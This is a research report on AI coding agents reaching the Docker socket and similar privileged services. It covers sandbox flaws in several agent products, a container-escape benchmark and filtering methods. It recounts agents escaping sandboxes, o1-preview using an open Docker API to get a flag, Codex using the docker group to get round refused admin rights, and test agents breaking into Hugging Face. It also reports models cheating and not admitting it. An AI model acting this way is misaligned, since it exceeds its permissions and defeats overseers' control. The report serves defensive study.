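A dangerous service can also be at a private network address, as in the Docker Desktop flaw CVE-2025-9074, and the proxy's check does not refuse such addresses. The list also does not limit Claude Code's web-fetching tool or local MCP servers, because both run outside the sandbox.

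## Which coding agents have shipped with such a service in reach?

In July 2026, security researchers reported that the coding agents Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could reach the Docker daemon from inside their sandboxes. The companies behind the agents disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Some open-source projects put the Docker socket inside the sandbox themselves.

### Cursor and CVE-2026-73218

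The main official record is NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), which covers Cursor for macOS before version 3.0.0. In Cursor's Auto-Run Sandbox mode, the agent runs commands in a sandbox without asking about each one. In affected versions, the agent could use Docker to start a container with access to the user's home folder. It could then read and change the files there and run commands on the Mac with the user's rights, without a further prompt from Cursor.

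The Mac also needed Docker Desktop and the Dev Containers CLI, a command-line tool that starts a project's development environment in a container. Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All* adds that network access had to be on. macOS treats a connection to a Unix socket as a network operation, so a sandbox that allows all network access can also let the agent reach Docker.

GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high severity. NVD has not added its own score. GitHub assumed that the attacker needs no account on the machine, but that the attack works only under certain conditions and requires some ordinary action by the user. Opening a project that contains a prompt injection would probably count as such an action.

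Cursor version 3.0, which fixed the flaw, came out on April 2, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026), but NVD didn't publish the CVE record until August 11. A company that waits for a CVE before forcing an update could have left its developers exposed for those four months. It had another reason to update by July 1, when The Hacker News described two more sandbox flaws fixed in version 3.0, each with a severity score of 9.8.

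### Three responses to the same exposure

Pillar reported the exposure to all three vendors, and Cursor fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report about Codex but classed it as informational, a label for useful reports that a company does not treat as vulnerabilities. OpenAI issued no CVE, because the exposure depended on how the user had configured Codex. The Gemini CLI team replied that the documentation already covered the risk.

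The CVE covers only Cursor, but some accounts make the fix sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors have patched, and Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding for all three products in one row marked as fixed.

Cursor's decision makes sense because Auto-Run Sandbox replaces approval prompts with a limit on the damage an agent can do. When the agent could reach Docker, the user had neither. Cursor writes the sandbox's rules and can block the connection, even though it does not make Docker and the user chose to install it.

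OpenAI's position is stronger than the word "informational" suggests, because a developer who keeps Codex's default settings and approves no exceptions should not be exposed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on the user's machine have no network access unless the user allows it. On a Mac, this should block the Docker socket too. The guide labels network access an elevated risk and describes an optional proxy that refuses every Unix socket the user has not listed.

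But developers have ordinary reasons to turn network access on, such as downloading packages. In May 2026, OpenAI's guide described the result as "unrestricted direct outbound access", which most readers would take to mean access to the internet. The accompanying warning is about malicious instructions in web content and gives developers no reason to think that the limit on writing files can also fail when Docker Desktop is running. The proxy would help, but it is off by default.

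OpenAI's argument from configuration is also not enough to show that the flaw isn't a vulnerability. Cursor's flaw depended on configuration too, and it received a CVE. The scoring system has a field for attacks that work only under certain conditions, which lowers a vulnerability's score but doesn't disqualify it as a vulnerability.

The Gemini CLI team did disclose some of the sandbox's limits. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains that the default profile on a Mac allows network access and lets the agent read most files. It also lists stricter profiles, including some that send network traffic through a proxy, and notes that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks". Users have to turn the sandbox on, so many who use it have probably read at least part of the guide.

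However, a reader of the guide would have to combine these statements with some knowledge of how macOS and Docker work to see the danger. In August 2026, the guide still described the sandbox as a "security barrier" and listed limiting file access to the project folder as a benefit. Someone running Docker Desktop may not get that benefit. Gemini CLI's default profile also leaves the network open, so Google cannot argue, as OpenAI can, that the user opened the route by changing a setting.

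The same guide tells people who want to use Gemini CLI's sandbox while running Gemini CLI inside a Docker container to share the host's Docker socket with that container, so that Gemini CLI can start a second container as the sandbox. The instructions do not warn that the socket gives anything running in the first container control of the host. Google's reply is the least convincing, because the documentation describes the settings involved but not what Docker can do with them.

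### Docker's share of the seven findings

Docker accounts for only one of the seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published in their July 2026 series. Four were about files in the project folder that a program outside the sandbox later trusted:

- Cursor's agent could replace a project's Python program, which an editor extension then ran outside the sandbox.
- Cursor's rules protected Git's data by its usual folder name, so the agent could put data elsewhere that made Git run a command.
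- Cursor's agent could write settings for hooks, which Cursor then ran without asking the user.
- Antigravity's agent could write a file of editor tasks that the editor later ran.

The series also includes Antigravity's allow-by-default Seatbelt profile and a flaw in Codex, which treated a Git command as safe because of its name, although some of the command's options were dangerous.

The four file-based flaws work without any connection to a service, so a sandbox that blocks every socket would still be open to them.

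These flaws can also affect developers who have never installed Docker. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists a score of 8.5 for the Cursor hook flaw, higher than the 7.7 for the Docker one. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) lists 7.7 for the Python flaw. Cursor 3.0.0 fixed the Docker flaw, but developers remained exposed to the Python one until version 3.1.2.

Pillar's account of the series may be influenced by its monitoring product, which watches for files that an agent writes and other programs then run. Cohen and colleagues write that every escape in the series follows this pattern. The Docker escape does not obviously fit it, because the agent can send the daemon a request without writing a file.

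Two vendors' responses also support Pillar's findings. Cursor fixed all four flaws in its product. OpenAI fixed the Git flaw in Codex version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity bug. The series covers only four products, so it gives no reason to think other agents are safer.

### ai-jail and OpenClaw

ai-jail is an open-source tool that puts coding agents in a sandbox. On Linux it combines bubblewrap, Landlock and a system-call filter, but until July 2026 it also gave the agent the Docker socket. The tool's maintainer, akitaonrails (2026), in *AI-Jail*, explains that versions through 1.15.x mounted the socket automatically whenever it existed at the usual location on the host, without a warning.

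On a Linux machine with the standard Docker daemon, the agent therefore had root access to the host. This was worse than the Cursor case, in which the agent gained only the user's rights. Anyone who had Docker and ran ai-jail with its defaults was exposed. Users could keep the socket out with an option or a setting, and the tool's lockdown and browser modes never included it.

A user reported the problem on July 25, 2026, and the maintainer released a fix the same day in version 1.16.0, which turns the socket off by default. Developers can turn it back on with an option or in the project's ai-jail settings file, and ai-jail then shows a warning that this effectively gives root on the host to whatever runs inside. Because a project can come with the socket already turned on in that file, the file is worth checking before running an agent on a stranger's code.

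ai-jail had documented its old default, much as the Gemini CLI team says its own documentation covers the risk. The maintainer had written that mounting the socket favored usability and knew that it was dangerous in the abstract, but now calls the default a design mistake and a vulnerability. The cases are not equal, because ai-jail put the socket into the sandbox while Gemini CLI failed to block it. Even so, people who turned on either sandbox had good reason to expect that it protected the rest of their files.

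OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that can run its tools in a Docker container. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27002*, before version 2026.2.15 an injected configuration could make OpenClaw start that container with dangerous options, such as access to host folders or the host's network. OpenClaw itself passed the settings to Docker, so the agent would not need the Docker socket. The fixed version rejects such options both when it reads the configuration and when it creates the container. For people who could not update, OSV's *CVE-2026-27002* advised against mounting system folders or the Docker socket into the sandbox.

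An agent product can also expose a powerful service of its own, as OpenCode did. Forkast reports a flaw with a severity score of 9.4 (CVE-2026-82533) in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source coding agent released in August 2026. The harness used an address supplied by the caller to decide whether to trust a request. Cursor's hook flaw already had a CVE in June, although Forkast calls the DeepSeek flaw the first confirmed case in which an agent's sandbox was itself the point of attack.

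### Penetration-testing agents

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and some now give part of this work to AI agents. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents built for penetration testing. They kept each product's default settings but turned on any optional sandbox or safety filter. They assumed that an attacker controlled the system under test and would try to trick the agent into running hostile code.

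The researchers reached the host in some form from 10 of the 12 agents, and could run any code on it in 8 cases. Three of the 12 had no operating-system sandbox, so hostile code was on the host from the start. The researchers got past the sandbox in 7 of the other 9.

Three of the nine could have the host's Docker socket mounted in one of their containers. DarkMoon mounted it in the container where the agent's commands run. PentAGI's sample settings enabled it, so everyone who followed the published quickstart exposed the socket without choosing to. CAI mounted it only in a development setup, and the researchers escaped from its normal container by using that container's extra privileges.

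Pasquini and colleagues explain six of the escapes in detail, four of which used a service that acted for the confined code. DarkMoon and PentAGI exposed Docker directly. RedAmon had an unauthenticated service that would start a container through the host's Docker daemon, although this gave access only to the host's network. AIRecon's container shared the host's network, so it could reach an unauthenticated control service on the host. In PentestAgent, the escape used a shared settings file that a program on the host later loaded, much like the Cursor hook flaw.

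These rates do not apply to ordinary coding agents. Penetration-testing tools often need extra privileges, for example to construct network packets by hand, and each added privilege weakens the container. Some of the projects are also small. DarkMoon had only 379 GitHub stars in June 2026, while PentAGI had 17,668.

The researchers work for Cracken, which sells an AI platform for security testing and so competes with the projects it criticizes. But anyone can check the most important claims, because the study lists the exact version of each agent and the code is public.

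### Why the exposure keeps coming back

Developers give agents access to Docker because the agents often cannot finish their work without it. A project's tests may need a temporary database that runs in a container. If the agent changes how the project builds its container image, the only real test is to build it. Alderson's *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* gives the example of Testcontainers, a tool that starts containers for tests. To use it, people often run Claude Code in a container with the host's Docker socket mounted. ai-jail's maintainer had similar work in mind and wanted to spare developers the configuration.

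Users soon complain when a vendor blocks Docker. In April 2026, an Antigravity user posted *Until version 1.21.6 the agent could use docker commands* on Google's developer forum. The user wanted to keep the sandbox on, but Docker commands failed with permission errors after an update. Reverting to the older version helped for a few days, until Antigravity required the update again. The agent then found a workaround, which the user considered annoying but was willing to use.

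One complaint is weak evidence of how many people are affected. But users quickly report a blocked tool and rarely notice a service left open, so a vendor that mainly responds to user reports will tend to open the socket. Vendors face the same uneven pressure with deny-by-default profiles.

As akitaonrails points out, tutorials, build systems and example projects nearly all assume a Docker daemon running as root at the usual address. The safer alternatives are harder to use: finer permissions are tedious to set up, and rootless containers cause problems with some networks and images. Build servers and remote code editors also mount the socket for convenience, so someone building a new sandbox may do the same because it looks normal.

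Giving a test tool the Docker socket was more reasonable when the developer decided what to run. A developer in the `docker` group can already use the daemon's privileges, so sharing the socket adds little risk if the developer trusts the tests. A coding agent writes new tests and runs them within minutes, sometimes after reading text from a stranger. Alderson argues that people usually think of code as either trusted or malicious, and that agents are neither.

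The table lists the disclosed cases in which an agent could reach Docker, directly or through a program that would start containers for it.

| Product | How Docker came within reach | Versions and conditions | Severity and response |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor on macOS | The sandbox did not block Docker Desktop | Before 3.0.0, with Docker Desktop, the Dev Containers CLI and network access | 7.7 (high); Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
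| Codex | The sandbox did not block Docker Desktop | Network access on, which is not the default | OpenAI paid for the report, called it informational and issued no CVE |
| Gemini CLI | The sandbox did not block Docker Desktop | Sandbox on, with network access, which the default macOS profile allows | The Gemini CLI team said the documentation covered the risk |
| ai-jail | The tool mounted the host's socket in the sandbox | Through 1.15.x, on any host with the socket at the usual location | The maintainer turned it off by default in 1.16.0 |
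| OpenClaw | The product passed unsafe container settings to Docker | Before 2026.2.15, if someone could inject a configuration | OpenClaw rejects such settings from 2026.2.15 |
| PentAGI | The sample settings mounted the host's socket | Default in the published quickstart | Pasquini and colleagues advise against ever mounting the socket |
| DarkMoon | The container that runs the agent's commands had the host's socket | As tested in 2026 | The same advice |
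| CAI | A container had the host's socket | Development setup only | The same advice |
| RedAmon | An unauthenticated service started containers on request | As tested in 2026; access to the host's network only | Pasquini and colleagues recommend separating the agent's commands from the services that control it |

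## Do AI agents find and use exposed services, and do they do it unasked?

An exposed Docker socket is dangerous in practice only if the agent notices it and knows how to use it. Researchers have mostly studied this by telling a model to break out of a container and counting how often it succeeds. This measures the model's ability to escape, but not its inclination to use the same opening unasked during ordinary work. A model that escapes easily when told to may never try it otherwise, and a much weaker model may use a powerful service it happens to find.

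There is good evidence about ability. The evidence about inclination consists mostly of single incidents, some of them poorly documented.

### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which a model has to get out of a container deliberately set up with a known weakness. The researchers are from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Four tasks involve orchestration (systems such as Kubernetes that manage many containers), eight involve the software and settings that run a container, and six involve the kernel.

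Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container does not endanger the researchers' own computers. The virtual machine holds a file containing a secret phrase, called the flag, which a model should be able to read only by escaping. To succeed, the model must submit the exact phrase, which guards against false claims of success. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 86.7% of the failed runs that the researchers checked.

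The model gets a command line, usually with root privileges inside the container, but no web search. It is told to escape but not which weakness the container has. In the main experiment, each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

An expert rated the difficulty of the tasks from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a security professional familiar with container escapes would need. Two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. The exposed Docker socket task got the lowest difficulty rating, with an estimated time of less than ten minutes.

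| Difficulty | Tasks | Examples | Runs in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | An exposed Docker socket; a Kubernetes account with too many permissions | Nearly all |
| 3 | 7 | Known flaws in runc | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | Flaws in old kernels; a Kubernetes flaw that exposes services on the host's localhost | None |

Across all the tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%. These totals reflect how easy the simplest tasks were. Opus 4.5 escaped in about 44 of its 90 runs (five attempts at each of 18 tasks). Fourteen of those escapes were on difficulty 3 tasks and none were on harder ones, so it escaped in all 30 runs on the six easiest tasks.

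Smaller models did much worse overall. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 16% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. But smaller models often did about as well as larger ones on the most direct misconfigurations, so a low overall score does not make it safe to leave a Docker socket within a model's reach.

Neither GPT-5 nor Opus 4.5 solved the task with the exposed localhost service. To solve it, a model must use a Kubernetes flaw (CVE-2020-8558) to reach the service and then exploit a bug in the service itself. Their failure is not very reassuring, because a debugger that accepts requests from anyone on localhost is a much easier target.

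Many runs cost about one dollar, and the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget grew by a fixed factor. A determined attacker can therefore make many attempts or pay for longer ones, and a model's failure on a small budget does not show that a container is secure.

### Looking for services without a hint

The researchers also ran a version in which they told the model what the weakness was. With small budgets, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, which suggests that much of the early difficulty lies in finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint still helped Opus 4.5, but GPT-5 did about as well without it.

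A Docker socket is easy to find because it is usually in a standard place and many tutorials mention it. In one published transcript, Opus 4.5 had been told to escape and looked for a Docker socket early in the task, though there wasn't one. This is a single transcript, but it suggests that the socket is among the first things a capable model checks.

Models also found four routes that the researchers had not intended. In two, a model logged in to the virtual machine from inside the container, using publicly known default login details. The researchers had exposed that login service by accident, even though they know far more about container security than most developers who set up an agent. In the other two, a model used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed these routes as they found them.

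### What the newer scores count

The benchmark became too easy within months. Marchand and colleagues added results for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and reported that Mythos Preview solved every task at least once.

Their update compares this with 56% for Opus 4.5, although the main results show that model succeeding in 49% of individual runs. The update describes the 56% as a share of "samples", the researchers' usual word for runs. It is probably instead the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, which would be 10 of 18, since the comparison is with a model that solved all 18 at least once.

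The update also gave the newer models 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement doesn't come only from better models. Mythos Preview still failed in 14 runs, so if it made 90 attempts, as in the main experiment, it succeeded in about 84% of them. On the same assumption, the other three models succeeded in 64% to 67% of theirs.

The sandbox crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, usually because the model had broken it while attempting an exploit. The researchers count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent. This rule is reasonable for kernel exploits but hardly affects the risk from Docker, since asking the daemon to start a container does not normally crash anything.

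The public tasks can no longer show whether models released after Mythos Preview are better at escaping. The researchers have kept a separate set of tasks private, which may still show this.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The tests differ from ordinary coding because the researchers told the models to escape and said they could do anything necessary to complete the challenge. The researchers also planted the weaknesses, and nobody was watching for an attack. The results therefore show what happens when a model tries to escape from a badly configured container, but not how often real containers have such weaknesses or how often a coding agent would try to use them.

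Most of the tasks also involve flaws in the kernel or runc, or containers with excessive permissions, rather than privileged local services, so the result for the Docker socket is more useful here than any model's overall score. The benchmark covers only containers, so it does not measure how well a model would find a way around Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

Other limits make the scores understate the models' ability. The models had no web search and used a fairly simple harness, and a better one might have helped them. Some models were also unwilling to do the tasks. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, far below the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and about 46% of its runs later contained language that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorization. In 92.3% of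 its failures, it stopped before the budget ran out.

A refusal did not always stop a model from finishing the task, so unwillingness may explain only part of GPT-5.2's low score. Refusal is also weak protection in everyday use. A model that refuses to "escape a container" might still start a container through Docker when a user asks it to fix a failing test, because that request does not look like an escape.

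### o1-preview and the Docker API

The best-documented case of a model using Docker unasked is in OpenAI's *o1 system card* from September 2024, which describes the tests and risks of the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models. OpenAI was testing o1-preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden phrase. In one attempt, the container with the vulnerable software failed to start because of a bug in the test system.

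The model could not connect to its target, so it searched the network for it. It found a Docker API that a misconfiguration had left open on the machine running the test. It used the API to find the broken container and briefly tried to find out why it had failed. When it could not repair the container, it used the API to start a modified copy, then read the flag from the copy's output.

Nobody had told o1-preview to use Docker, and the test did not depend on it. The model had permission to attack the container, but not the machine that ran the test. OpenAI considers the behavior "benign" and compares it to ordinary system administration. OpenAI also sees elements of power seeking, because when the model's goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

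Both descriptions fit. The model first tried to repair the container, as a human administrator might. But it then used its Docker access to get the flag without solving the challenge, instead of stopping to report that the test was broken.

According to OpenAI, the model in this case was a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training given to the released version, and the only protected information OpenAI describes it obtaining is the flag. Later accounts sometimes make the case sound worse. For example, Marchand and colleagues attribute it to o1 and say that the model read protected files. OpenAI also says that its test system remained secure because it did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), which covers the finished o1, reports that the company did not observe the same kind of shortcut in its cybersecurity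 tests of that model.

OpenAI rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk as low, yet the model recognized an open Docker API and used it correctly. An agent that can write a Docker configuration file already has most of the knowledge needed to do this.

### Codex and the `docker` group

In 2026, a developer reported on X that Codex had found a way around not having administrator rights on their PC. Thunderbong's Hacker News thread, *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*, brought the post to a wider audience.

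The blog post *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents* gives the most detailed retelling. In this version, Codex was running in the background and needed administrator rights for a task, but the system refused them twice. Codex then noticed that the user belonged to the `docker` group, whose members effectively have root access, and used Docker to replace live system settings with a backup copy. Codex explained how it had done this when the developer asked.

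Shahin, in *What Codex's 'sudo workaround' actually means for production agents*, says instead that Codex added itself to the group. The blog's version is more plausible because, as Docker's instructions show, adding a user to the group normally requires administrator rights, which Codex lacked. Neither retelling is neutral, since the blog argues for replacing Docker and Shahin is developing a product that restricts what agents can do.

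The report rests on one user's post and two retellings that differ on a basic fact. Neither retelling includes the user's exact request or indicates whether Codex's sandbox was on. If the user described the incident correctly, it shows that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

Still, the behavior is believable. It takes about as much skill as the easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, and other people in the Hacker News discussion described similar experiences. One ran Claude in a virtual machine without permission to push code changes. Claude looked for another way and tried a GitHub login it had found, which failed only because that login could not push changes either. Another user said that an agent, probably GitHub Copilot, had changed its own settings to reach files outside the project folder because the user had "forgotten" to give it permission. These are anecdotes too,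 and people are more likely to post about an agent that gets around a restriction than about one that stops and asks.

### Incidents during tests in 2026

In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of their sandbox through Artifactory, a server that stores and distributes software packages. Artifactory was a shared service rather than one on the agents' own machine.

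In May, the agents had used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised it, which led to an outage. They then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in it to escape their sandbox and reach the internet. According to OpenAI, a highly capable internal-only research model was mainly responsible for the break-in, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

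Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained root control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Getting out through Artifactory required a bug, whereas an agent can escape through the Docker socket with an ordinary request. But both routes depend on a service that someone gave the agent access to for a good reason. A package server, for example, is a common way to give coding agents the software packages they need without opening the whole internet. The agents' messages to each other also show that an agent can use a service in ways its operators did not plan, even before it finds a flaw.

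Several other incidents from 2026 show models going beyond a task's limits, but their published descriptions don't mention a local service:

- OpenAI paused a model before its release because it had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.
- AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.
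- Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model got instructions to escape from a sandbox. Futurism recounts it alongside examples of reckless behavior, but trying to escape on request is evidence of ability, not of inclination.

The AISI incidents happened in a setting that encouraged intrusion. OpenAI notes that the instructions told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts. An agent told to hack one system may be more likely to attack another than an agent told to fix a bug, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often such incidents would happen in everyday coding.

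### Problem-solving or disregard for a limit

Some people who discussed the Codex report saw ordinary problem-solving, in which one method failed and the agent used another that happened to work. Others thought Codex had gone around a limit it should have recognized.

Permission errors are often ambiguous, which favors the problem-solving view. A command that asks for a password will usually fail in a background session because nobody is there to type it, and the agent can't tell from the error whether the user wanted to forbid the action or had not thought about it. The user's account also belonged to the `docker` group, so the system allowed what Codex did. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion preferred agents that find such solutions and did not want companies to weaken them.

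The paired scenarios in *Overeager Coding Agents* also support this view, because Claude Code stopped overstepping once the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch.

But people often recognize limits without a written rule. Another commenter had used the same Docker method years earlier, as a new employee whose manager had forgotten to grant administrator rights on a shared server. The commenter asked the manager first. Codex apparently did not ask, and Shahin argues that this matters more than the method. A good junior engineer would also look for a workaround, but would not take more power without telling anyone.

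AISI's tests are stronger evidence that models sometimes ignore limits. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules forbid it. Every model it tested for this behavior tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

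These were also hacking tests, and the definition counts both breaking a stated rule and going outside a scope that the model may have misunderstood. The rates therefore don't show how often a model knowingly broke a rule, but they make it hard to believe that every case is an innocent search for a working tool.

### What would settle the question

To separate the two explanations, researchers could give coding agents an ordinary task, such as repairing a failing test, on a machine where the Docker socket is open but not needed. Some agents would get no instructions about Docker, some would see only a permission error, and others would get a clear rule against using it. If only the agents without the rule used Docker, that would support the problem-solving explanation. If many agents used it despite the rule, they would be disregarding a known limit.

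Researchers could also vary whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the task, which would help show why it uses Docker. An agent that uses Docker only when it would otherwise have to give up is responding to pressure from the task, while one that uses it even when the permitted way is easy may not be treating the rule as important. Researchers could also record whether the agent asks before using Docker and whether it mentions Docker in its final report.

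To tell whether an agent misunderstood the rule or knowingly broke it, researchers would have to compare what agents do under different instructions. Asking the agent afterward would not be enough, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating. AISI also found that models often did not reason about cheating in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, so a transcript with no sign of bad intent is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood.

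Whether Codex acted acceptably depends largely on the user's original request. SonOfLilit, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion, thought overwriting those settings would be fine if the user had asked Codex to restore them from a backup, but dangerous if Codex had decided to do so while investigating another problem. Even in the first case, the user might have expected Codex to ask before using Docker to get around the refusal.

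### Why both explanations lead to the same access rule

If agents overstep because nobody has stated the limit, giving clearer instructions and having agents ask first would prevent much of the harm. If they ignore limits they know about, model developers need to change the training and monitor the agents more closely.

The reason an agent gets past a restriction matters less to someone deciding whether it should be able to reach the Docker socket, because a helpful agent that misunderstands a refusal can overwrite the same system file as one that ignores a rule.

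Stating the limit in the prompt worked very well for Claude Code and is much easier than blocking a service developers need. It is worth doing, but it may not be enough on its own. The result comes from one set of scenarios, and an agent may lose or ignore an instruction during a long session. Prompt injection could also override it. SonOfLilit points out that if an agent does something without hesitation when the user asks, it will also do it in response to an injected instruction.

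A user should therefore give an agent access to a service only if they would accept the agent doing everything the service allows. On most developers' machines, the Docker socket allows more than the user would accept, and even o1-preview, which was weak at hacking, could already use Docker's API.

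## Can access to a privileged service be narrowed instead of refused?

Running tests against a database in a container requires only some of what the Docker daemon can do. Several tools try to give a program access to only part of a service by checking each request and refusing some. How well this protects the host depends on what the check examines and what information is needed to decide correctly.

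| Method | What it inspects | What a correct decision depends on |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Socket proxy | The type of request, and sometimes its contents | What each request can do, including through settings added in later versions |
| Docker authorization plugin | The caller's name, the type of request and most contents | Who is really asking, and what the contents would change on the host |
| Enhanced Container Isolation | A new container's settings, its image and the Docker commands it sends | Every way of asking for the socket, and what an approved image will do with it |
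| D-Bus filter | The service and operation that a message names | What that service does when it receives the message |
| Broker | A choice from a short list | Whether each operation is safe with any files the agent may have written |
| Exclusion list | The text of a command | What the command will do with files the agent can edit |
| Human approval | The text of a command, and anything else the person opens | The same, and whether the command fits the task |

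### Socket proxies

A socket proxy is a program that connects to the real Docker socket and passes on only the requests its rules allow. LinuxServer.io's *socket-proxy* divides Docker's API into sections, such as containers, images and networks, which an administrator can turn on separately. By default, a caller can do little more than check that Docker is running, ask for its version and follow its events. Another setting controls whether callers can make changes or only read.

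LinuxServer.io offers the proxy for programs like Traefik, which directs web traffic to containers and mainly needs a list of those running. Such a program makes the same few requests, so an administrator can allow those and refuse the rest.

A coding agent that tests software in containers has to create them, and the request to create a container also specifies which host folders to share with it. If the proxy refuses that request, the tests fail, but if it allows the request without checking the contents, the agent keeps most of the daemon's power.

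CodesWhat's *sockguard* is a newer proxy that reads the contents of requests to create a container. It refuses those that would give the container elevated privileges, use the host's network or share a host folder the administrator has not listed. In April 2026 it was still pre-release software, and it did not read the contents of requests to build an image or run a program in an existing container. It rejected rules that allowed those requests unless the administrator explicitly accepted the risk.

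A proxy can also change a request instead of refusing it. js-murph's *docker socket proxy* can replace, add or delete settings before Docker receives them, so an administrator can enforce a setting no matter what the caller asked for. Its documentation says it is "definitely not an appropriate replacement" for a secure way of running containers.

The proxy also needs protection. LinuxServer.io tells administrators to treat the proxy's port like the Docker socket and never expose it to a public network.

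### The gap between a request and its effect

A filter must allow or block a request before it runs, so it can check only the request, while the harm comes from the effect on the host. Docker's API often has several ways to produce the same effect. For example, a caller can get a file by sharing the file's folder with a new container or by copying the file out of a container that already has it. A rule that covers only one of these methods leaves the file exposed.

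A request to start an existing container identifies the container but does not repeat its settings, so whether the request is safe depends on the container's existing configuration. LinuxServer.io's proxy can allow callers to start containers even when it otherwise limits them to reading. That suits a tool that restarts crashed services, but the proxy's rules do not limit what a container can reach once it is running.

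Read access also needs to be split into separate permissions. VulnCheck's *docker-socket-proxy through 0.5.0 Insufficient Access Control Granularity Exposes Container Filesystems* reports that one switch in Tecnativa's proxy gave callers more access than intended. LinuxServer.io, which based its own proxy on Tecnativa's, added separate switches for several kinds of read access in August 2026.

The API can also grow or vary between products. Podman offers two APIs on the same socket, its own and a Docker-compatible one. LinuxServer.io added a separate set of switches for Podman's own API in June 2026, so administrators now have to consider both.

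A filter that refuses every type of request it does not recognize can still pass an unfamiliar setting inside a request it allows. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse unfamiliar settings too, and then an ordinary Docker update could break the developer's tests.

### Authorization plugins

An authorization plugin does similar work inside Docker. Before the daemon carries out a request, it sends the request to the plugin, which approves or denies it. If several plugins are installed, all of them must approve the request. The check also applies to programs that contact the daemon directly instead of using the `docker` command.

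According to Docker, the daemon sends the plugin the caller's name and the type of request, along with the request's contents if they are text or JSON. When a caller opens a live session inside a container, the plugin can approve or refuse the session, but it does not receive what the caller sends afterward.

A plugin cannot use the caller's name to distinguish Alice from her agent when both connect through the local Unix socket. Docker takes the name from the certificate that a caller presents over an encrypted connection, and programs using the socket do not normally present one. An administrator could give the agent its own certificate, but would also have to block the agent's access to the socket.

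Plugins have failed twice because they did not receive the information they needed. In CVE-2024-41110, a caller could make the daemon send the plugin a request without its contents, and the plugin might then approve a request it would otherwise have refused. A plugin that refused whenever the contents were missing would have been safer.

Docker fixed this flaw in version 18.09.1 in January 2019, but did not carry the fix forward to version 19.03 and later. The company identified the mistake in April 2024 and released patches on July 23. Docker Desktop included affected versions of the daemon through 4.32.0, and version 4.33 contains the fix.

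CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Docker Engine* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, while Docker called the likelihood of an attack low. Both can be right because the score reflects how much damage an attack could do. Only people who relied on plugins were exposed, and Docker Desktop does not use any by default.

The 2024 fix was incomplete. Docker's *CVE-2026-34040* describes another way to make the daemon leave out a request's contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026) lists the severity as 8.8 and the fixed version as 29.3.1.

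Docker advised people who could not update immediately to avoid plugins that base decisions on a request's contents, and to give only trusted parties access to the API. But without the contents, a plugin cannot distinguish a harmless new container from one that shares the host's root directory, so the safe workaround for a coding agent was to refuse access altogether.

### Enhanced Container Isolation

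Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional feature for Docker Business subscribers, normally stops containers from mounting the Docker socket. Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation* explains that the feature also stops them from sharing the virtual machine's network or changing Docker's configuration files. An employee's container therefore can't undo the restrictions an administrator has set for the virtual machine.

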